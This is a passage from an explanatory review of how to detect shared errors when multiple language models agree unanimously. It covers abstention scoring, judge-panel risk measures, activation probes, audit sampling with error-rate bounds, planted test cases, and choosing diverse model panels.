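Some models also change their answers more easily than others. With Llama-3.1-8B, wrong consensus flipped up to 54.2% of the time and right consensus up to 28.3%. A user would catch more errors with this model but would have to review many more right answers.

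### Deciding when to abstain

ProbeGuard counts how many of the eight new answers match the original and combines that count with the comparison of reasons. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA, compared with 0.642 for the count alone. The average probability that the model gave to the words of its own explanations takes much less computation and did almost as well, at 0.680. Using all three raised the AUROC to 0.730.

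Denisov-Blanch and colleagues concluded that no rule based on agreement, stated confidence or predicted popularity can reliably replace an outside check. These results do not contradict that conclusion, since 0.730 is far from reliable, but they show that a model's own output contains some information about whether a unanimous answer is right, even when the votes contain none.

To turn the score into a decision, ProbeGuard needs questions that all the models answered the same way and whose correct answers are known. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the system tries 20 possible cut-offs for the score. For each cut-off, it counts the errors among the answers that score higher. It accepts the cut-off only if a true error rate above the maximum would produce so few errors less than 1 time in 800. It then uses the accepted cut-off that keeps the most answers.

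Suppose the maximum error rate is 15% and 200 answers score above a cut-off. At a true error rate of 15%, we would expect 30 errors, but the cut-off passes only if there are 15 or fewer. The test is this strict because the system tries many cut-offs, and one could otherwise pass by luck. If future questions resemble the calibration questions, the chosen cut-off will keep the error rate below the maximum at least 95% of the time.

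With a maximum of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. If these rates held for all 746 questions, it would answer about 413 and get about 37 of them wrong. The other 333 would go to a human reviewer, who would find errors in about 63, or one in five, compared with one in seven or eight if the cases were chosen at random.

A system could have met the 15% limit here by answering everything, because only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. ProbeGuard abstained so often largely because it had too few calibration questions to prove that more answers were safe. With more calibration questions, it answered 89.2%. At a stricter limit of 10%, it answered only 21.9% even with the larger set, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

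The limit also holds only on average. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of unanimous answers were wrong, and 19.1% of those that ProbeGuard accepted were still wrong, although there were only 42 such questions. A hospital that handles many emergencies would need to calibrate the system on its own cases. The study used multiple-choice questions and three models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger models could have quite different flip rates.

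### Changing the conditions for a panel of judges

Two panels of AI judges can cast identical votes for different reasons. In one, every judge gives response A a 99% chance of being better than response B. In the other, every judge gives it 55%. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use these probabilities to estimate the risk that a panel's verdict is wrong. Their method, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), does not need known answers. It uses three signals:

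- Ambiguity (*U*): how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split.
- Mismatch (*C*): how poorly the other judges' responses predict each judge's probability.
- Sensitivity (*S*): how much the probabilities change when the two responses swap places or the grading instructions change.

To calculate all three, SCUR fits a statistical model that allows for each judge's habits, such as a tendency to favour A, and for the effects of changing the order or the instructions. It then converts each signal into a percentile by comparing the item with a set of other items, and combines the percentiles:

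risk = 1 − ∛((1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S))

Percentiles of 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833 give a risk of 0.955, but one extreme signal can be enough to produce a high score. In one example, every judge preferred response A, while people preferred B. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482, but swapping the responses showed that the unanimous verdict depended partly on their order. Sensitivity was higher than for almost any other item, which raised the risk to 0.967.

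Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five sets of judgments, and it ranked errors modestly better than the simpler measures they tried. On MMLU questions, the panel was wrong 23% of the time. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest SCUR risk, 6.2% were wrong, compared with 7.9% when they chose the half using only the uncertainty in the judges' average probability.

They also compared verdicts with others on which each judge had voted the same way, so that the votes carried no information. SCUR had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.621 for the best simpler measure. This comparison includes split votes, such as 4-to-1 verdicts matched with other 4-to-1 verdicts, so it does not show how well SCUR works on unanimous verdicts alone. Their test of "high-consensus" verdicts has the same limitation, because it includes any verdict that at least 80% of the judges supported.

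SCUR is least useful for misconceptions that every judge holds firmly. The judges' probabilities are then extreme, so ambiguity is low, and each judge's response matches what the others predict, so mismatch is low too. If the misconception also persists when the order or instructions change, SCUR will rate the verdict as safe. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share systematic errors.

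### Reading a second model's internal activity

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

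Measuring variation between samples did not reliably detect self-consistent errors. One common method had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Probes of the model's internal activity, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, did better. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, probes that read the answering model scored 0.75 to 0.86.

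Tan and colleagues then gave the answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's internal activity. The second model does not write anything, so this check takes much less computation than generating more answers. Combining the two probes improved detection in every case, with scores of 0.81 to 0.93. They also compared several second models for checking Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, where a probe of Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825.

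| Second model | Probe of second model alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Models from a different family did slightly better, but size mattered more. The large Qwen model beat the small Llama model even though it came from the same family as the model it was checking. Much of the gain may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from differences in its mistakes.

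The method needs access to both models' internal activity, which companies do not usually give users of their commercial models. It also assumes that models seldom share self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That low rate seems to conflict with the evidence that models often share errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models chose the same wrong answer on 42% to 60% of the questions both got wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed the same competition mathematics problem, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

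The higher figures leave out questions that either model got right, while the 9.6% includes questions that Llama answered correctly. The 9.6% also counts a shared error only if Llama repeated it in every sample. Suppose Llama was wrong on 30% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, gave Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases, and repeated it in every sample for half of those matches. The overlap would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, even though the models usually gave the same answer when both were wrong. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models, one much larger than the other.

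The remaining 9.6% matters most to someone who already compares the two models' answers. Llama does not consistently repeat Qwen's other self-consistent errors, so comparing answers can expose most of them without a probe. On the shared errors, both models give the same wrong answer every time, and the second model's internal activity may look the same as it does for a right answer. Tan and colleagues did not report separately how well their probe detects these shared errors, so its high scores may come mostly from errors that comparing answers would already have caught.

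## Testing a verification system for shared blind spots

Searching for counter-evidence can check one unanimous answer, while an audit estimates how often a whole system accepts wrong answers and looks for what those errors have in common. The auditor needs a way to find the truth for a sample of cases, but doesn't need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 complaints about its products and wants to find every one that reports an injury. Software extracts the main message from each complaint, and four models from different developers read that message and answer yes or no. Staff read a complaint only when the models disagree.

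| Models' answers | Complaints | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 8,000 | Nobody |
| All no | 80,000 | Nobody |
| Split | 12,000 | Staff |

### Sampling the agreed cases

The auditor draws 300 complaints at random from those where every model answered no, and another 300 from those where every model answered yes. A person reads each complaint in full, including any attachments, without seeing the models' answers. Reading only the extracted message would repeat any mistake in the extraction.

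If the reader finds no errors among the 300 noes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all the noes is below about 1%. If 1% were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. For a sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 100 cases give a limit of 3% and 1,000 give 0.3%. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

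Even a 1% error rate among the unanimous noes may be too high, because it would mean 800 missed injuries when the models unanimously found only 8,000. The yeses need their own sample because 300 cases drawn from all the agreed complaints would include only about 27 of them, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms well.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) audited a system like this at Amazon. Seven models, each with three prompts, judged labels on 12,726 products, and experts saw only the labels that the majority contradicted. An expert then reviewed 400 of the labels that the system had accepted, and overturned 12 of the 300 on which the judges had split but none of the 100 on which they were unanimous.

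Finding 0 errors in 100 is encouraging, but the error rate could still be 3%. The judges were unanimous on about 4,600 products, so more than 100 of those labels could be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues also report 100% accuracy for unanimous labels, but they counted labels accepted without review as correct.

An auditor can sample suspicious cases more heavily, as long as the estimate corrects for it. Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's unanimous noes came with attachments, which the software ignores. The auditor reads 150 of these and finds 6 errors, then reads 150 of the other 70,000 and finds none. The estimate is 4% of 10,000, or 400 missed injuries, which is 0.5% of all the noes. Dividing 6 by 300 would give 2%, which is four times too high. Even though the second sample had no errors, the 70,000 it came from could still have an error rate of 2%, which would add 1,400 missed injuries.

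*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity test for AI agents, applies the same correction. Reviewers who had not seen the earlier labels checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of LLM review had agreed, and changed the labels on two. Both tasks came from a group that the audit had sampled heavily, so weighting lowered the estimated error rate from 2.2% to 0.85%. The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because the groups with no observed errors may still contain some.

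Random selection allows a few hundred cases to represent the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts outputs by the model's stated confidence and audits a random sample from each group. The estimate would be valid even if stated confidence were unrelated to accuracy. If the retailer instead let staff choose which 300 noes to read, finding them all correct would prove only that those 300 were correct.

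### What to report alongside agreement

After finding that four models had missed the same debt covenants because of rules they shared, Gun proposed reporting four things with any agreement rate:

- Which documents the system covers and what the researcher wants to find, stated separately from the categories in the prompt.
- How often each model answers yes. A researcher who adjusts agreement for chance should give both Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, since the two can move in opposite directions.
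- What happens to each pair of models when the researcher changes a rule that doesn't require running them again. The report should count the cases that both models switch, and the switches by one model that create or end a disagreement.
- The results of checking random samples of unanimous yeses, unanimous noes and, for an estimate covering every case, split answers too.

The first item matters if the retailer counts a rash as an injury but the prompt covers only wounds and hospital visits. All four models could then follow the prompt correctly and miss every rash.

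The third item reveals changes that don't show up in the agreement rate. When Gun counted covenants found in exhibits, both models in one pair changed their answers from no to yes on 384 reports. The pair began disagreeing on another 102 reports and stopped disagreeing on 54, so total disagreements rose by only 48.

### Planting cases with known answers

A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of error. If one complaint in 5,000 describes an electric shock as "a tingle", a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 94% of the time. An auditor who suspects that models overlook this wording can write 100 complaints that use it and mix them with the real ones. The auditor should also add 100 plainly described injuries and 100 harmless complaints with similar wording, to see whether the system catches ordinary cases and how often it raises false alarms.

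Suppose each model misses 40 of the 100 "tingle" complaints. If their errors were independent, all four would miss about 3 of the same complaints (0.4⁴ is 2.6%). If all four miss the same 30, the auditor has found a shared blind spot. The system's miss rate across all injuries may differ from 30%, because it depends on how often customers write this way.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

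The models found Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so the final set included subtler ones, many made by deleting text. Litvak did not check every error by hand or measure false alarms, and it is unclear how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Still, the seven omissions suggest that an audit should test whether models detect missing information as well as wrong information.

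In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had the AI systems review clean copies. The errors had three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. A misquoted citation, for example, ranged from a small change in a number to a reversed conclusion. This grading shows how severe an error has to be before the reviewers notice it. But language models inserted the errors, and they may be less likely to invent the kinds that models overlook. A person should therefore write at least some of the planted errors.

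When one model writes and another reviews, Ghanem suggests comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. A reviewer that misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the others has a ratio of 3, while a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem recommends calculating this ratio for each kind of flaw, replacing the planted cases regularly, and repeating the test whenever either model changes. Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing their names, so a model can change without the operator's knowledge.

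### Changing what the models share

The auditor can also change one thing that all four models share, such as the prompt or the choice of documents, and see which answers change. For example, the retailer could let the models read attachments as well as the main message.

| | Main message only | With attachments |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 8,000 | 8,700 |
| All no | 80,000 | 79,250 |
| Split | 12,000 | 12,050 |

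The share of complaints on which the models disagree stays at about 12%, but 700 complaints have changed from a unanimous no to a unanimous yes. Staff would have seen none of them under either rule. The change shows that those answers depend on the attachments. The auditor still has to read a sample to find out whether the complaints report injuries.

Before making the change, the auditor should rerun the system exactly as it was. When Gun did this with one model on 500 reports, 2.8% of its answers changed. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when a model graded the same project again, its marks differed by almost four percentage points on average. Without a repeat run, an auditor could mistake this variation for an effect of the new rule.

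Some shared rules do affect agreement. When Gun turned off the rule that discarded covenants in contracts not labelled as debt, disagreement fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the models had often labelled the same contract differently. The rule had also made all four models miss covenants in 56 reports, so a change in agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

Asking a question and its opposite provides a check that needs no known answers. The retailer could ask whether a complaint reports an injury, then ask separately whether it reports no injury. A model that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of opposite claims. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they have both accepted a false claim.

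The method misses an error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The number of contradictions is therefore a minimum estimate of the number of shared errors, and a panel that never contradicts itself may still share many.

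### Asking questions with no right answer

If a question has no right answer, models can't be agreeing because they know the answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, for example, gave models random strings. The retailer could remove the description of the incident from complaints and still require a yes or no answer.

As with the random strings, the auditor must allow for the models' general tendency to give one answer. If each model answers no 80% of the time, all four will agree on 41% of these complaints (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), even if nothing in the text affects their answers. Agreement well above that level suggests that the models are responding to the same irrelevant cue, such as an angry tone.

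The test can't show how often such habits decide real cases, but it can show what the system does when it has no evidence. In 739 of the annual reports that Gun studied, the selection rules found no text for the models to read, and the pipeline recorded all of these as unanimous noes. Gun's readers found no covenant in a sample of 40, so the rule caused no visible harm there, but a system that treats unreadable complaints the same way could miss many injuries. Letting the models answer "cannot tell" and sending those cases to a person would be safer.

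### Choosing and training different models

The planted and sampled cases also provide data for choosing a better panel. For two models, Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. If the more accurate model accepts 10 of 100 false claims and the other accepts 6 of those 10, the other model exposes 40% of the errors.

Ten candidate models can form 210 different panels of four. The panel with the fewest shared errors in a test will owe that result partly to luck, so the retailer should test that panel again on new cases.

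Using different models seems to help, but the benefit is hard to separate from that of using better models. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. A smaller outside model did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

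Developers could also train models to fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for models that sort cases into two categories. Suppose 20% of models trained on random samples of data get a particular case wrong. Three models trained on separate samples will then all get it wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if 90% of models get it wrong, all three will be wrong 73% of the time, so using separate samples does little to prevent a misconception that models learn from nearly every sample.

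Training several models on the same sample with different random starting points can help too, but only if the errors come from the random choices made in training. If the sample lacks the necessary information, every model may fail. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members can repay despite unusual finances. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may wrongly reject the group's members. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%.

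Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound for *replicable* training methods, which usually give the same answer when the data sample changes but the random choices stay the same. Let *q* be the chance that one training run gets a case wrong, and ρ the chance that its answer changes with the sample. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that *k* runs on the same sample all get the case wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With *q* at 5% and ρ at 1%, the chance that three runs all get the case wrong is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples. But replicable methods need much more data, so Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical in most cases.

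This work is theoretical and leaves text-generating models to future research. Splitting the training data would also give each language model less to learn from, and a company that buys access to finished models can't split their training data.

### Adding checks of another kind

A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment can find errors that the whole panel shares. For example, the retailer could phone a sample of customers and ask whether anyone was hurt. This would also find injuries that customers left out of their written complaints.

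In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, such checks helped in some cases but not others. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the planted numerical errors when it only read the text and 91% when it could run code as an agent. Skepthical, the team's own reviewing system, had to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Its advantage on citation errors disappeared on the machine-learning papers, possibly because the models already knew the literature. Skepthical also used computer algebra, but GPT-5.5 found about as many mathematical errors without it.

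A different kind of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined errors made by a model built to return decisions and found that LLM judges repeated most of them. This may be because the written criterion clearly supported one answer while the human label gave another. In that case, the retailer should rewrite the criterion or check the label, since another model that reads the same criterion will probably agree with the others.

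Even exact checks cover only what someone has specified. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but, as Ghanem points out, not that the specification itself is right. Software that searches for known types of flaw will also miss a flaw in a business rule it was never given.

Human reviewers also make mistakes and can lose their independence. Ghanem recommends that they record their own judgment before they see the model's. In a test Gun describes, two experts judged 100 replacement quotations and disagreed on 17. Two language models agreed on 86 of the same quotations, but both experts disagreed with the models on six of those. Having two people label the audit sample separately shows how much the estimated error rate depends on who labels it.

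### Unanimity as a possible warning

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, advises companies to treat unanimous agreement "in ambiguous or novel situations" as a possible warning sign. It also recommends human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training.

Gradient Institute's main evidence is the study by Kim and colleagues, which it summarises as finding that pairs of models, from a set of over 350, agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The 60% figure comes from the smaller leaderboard of 71 models, and the average on the larger one was 42%. Either figure supports claim (a), that shared errors make unanimity weaker evidence. But Gradient Institute's advice depends on claim (c), that unanimity can be a warning on certain kinds of question, and it reports no test of that claim.

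The advice about where to look is still reasonable. The retailer could decide in advance that complaints about newly launched products count as novel, and send staff a random sample of the unanimous answers to those complaints. If these answers are wrong more often than unanimous answers about older products, the retailer should review more of them. To find out whether unanimity itself is a bad sign, the retailer would also have to compare their error rate with that of majority answers about the same new products in cases where the models disagreed.

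### An experiment on whether unanimity lowers trust

A direct test would start with new questions that experts write without checking which ones models get wrong. Two other experts would confirm each answer without seeing any model's response and remove questions they could not settle. This would avoid both the filtering and the faulty answer keys that inflate unanimous error rates on existing tests.

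Five current models from different developers would each answer once, without seeing the others' answers. Suitable candidates from Alexander's September 2026 tests include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. These models differ in ability, so the researchers should also test a panel of models with similar accuracy.

The test should measure difficulty independently of how often the panel fails. Jo and colleagues showed that when similar models set the difficulty, their shared errors look like hard questions. Testers could instead use the success rate of people who did not write the questions, and ask experts to rate each question's ambiguity and novelty before any model answers it. A working system could also use expert ratings like these, because they don't require knowing the right answer.

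The researchers would mainly compare the accuracy of unanimous and four-to-one answers to questions of similar difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, they would need about 360 answers of each kind. If the panel were unanimous on a fifth of the hard questions and split four to one on another fifth, that would take about 1,800 hard questions. The researchers could also check whether agreement from another model should ever lower trust in an answer, by comparing the accuracy of unanimous answers from every possible panel of two, three, four and five models.

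If unanimous answers to hard questions were less accurate than four-to-one answers, and a second set of questions gave the same result, claim (b) would be true for questions of that kind. If accuracy instead rose with agreement at every level of difficulty, ambiguity and novelty, a dissenting vote would not be a reason to trust the majority more, though a unanimous answer could still be wrong.
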